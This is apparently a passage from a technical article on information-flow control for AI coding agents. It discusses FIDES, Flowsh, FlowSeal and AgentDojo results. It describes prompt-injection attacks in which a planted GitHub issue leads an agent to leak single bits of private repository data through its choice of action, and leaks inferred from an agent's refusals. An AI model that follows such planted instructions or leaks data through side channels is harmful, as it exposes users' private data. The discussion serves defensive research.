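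Hiding data in variables slows the spread of labels, since a value the planner never reads does not affect the label of its context. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that the new answer needs only their labels. Other proposed methods would estimate how much each input contributed, but relying on these estimates would mean accepting some risk of releasing private data.

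Without an approver, Flowsh's completion rate depended heavily on the kind of data. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that used untrusted but public data, but only six of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data.

### Leaks through the agent's choices

A planted issue might ask the agent to take one harmless-looking action if `client-billing` uses a certain library and a different action if it does not. Neither action has to contain private text. If the policy does not treat either action as sending data out, and the attacker can see which one the agent took, the attacker learns one bit of information. Leaking one bit at a time is far too slow for stealing a repository, but a single bit can reveal whether a company uses software with a known flaw.

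Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that when an agent refuses to change some records in a mixed list, an outsider may infer which ones are genuine. Their defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every write and compares it with the protected records. In a test on live Gmail and Notion services, it reduced this kind of leak from 34.7% to zero. But a language model makes the comparison, so this part of the defence doesn't follow a fixed rule. Shim and colleagues also left prompt injection out of their study.

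A stronger property called non-interference would also rule out leaks through choices. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would in effect ban public writes after any private read. GitHub likewise excludes side channels and covert channels (unintended ways of passing information) from the threats its agentic workflows are designed to resist.

Restricted answers in FIDES have a related weakness. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer about untrusted text influence an important action because the answer carries only one bit. But the rule for combining labels gives a hundred such answers together the same label as one, so the policy would need a separate count to limit the total. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results do not show how much this matters in practice.

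### When the plan depends on a stranger's text

Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the agent could choose its actions before reading the data. The agent had to read the data first in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions, as its designers intended.

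An agent working on a GitHub issue often has to read a bug report before it can decide which file to change. If everything it uses is public, a permitted-flow policy still lets it propose a fix. The date error in `garden-planner` is a harder case because the developer has already fixed it in `client-billing`. To reuse that fix, the agent has to read a stranger's report and a private file, then publish something derived from both.

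Labels cannot distinguish this task from an attack. In both, the agent reads an outsider's text and then tries to put data from a private repository on a public page. The difference is that the developer wants this particular release, so someone has to read the proposed change and approve it. With flow control, the host can ask for approval only in such cases and show the developer which private repository the code came from and who will be able to read it.
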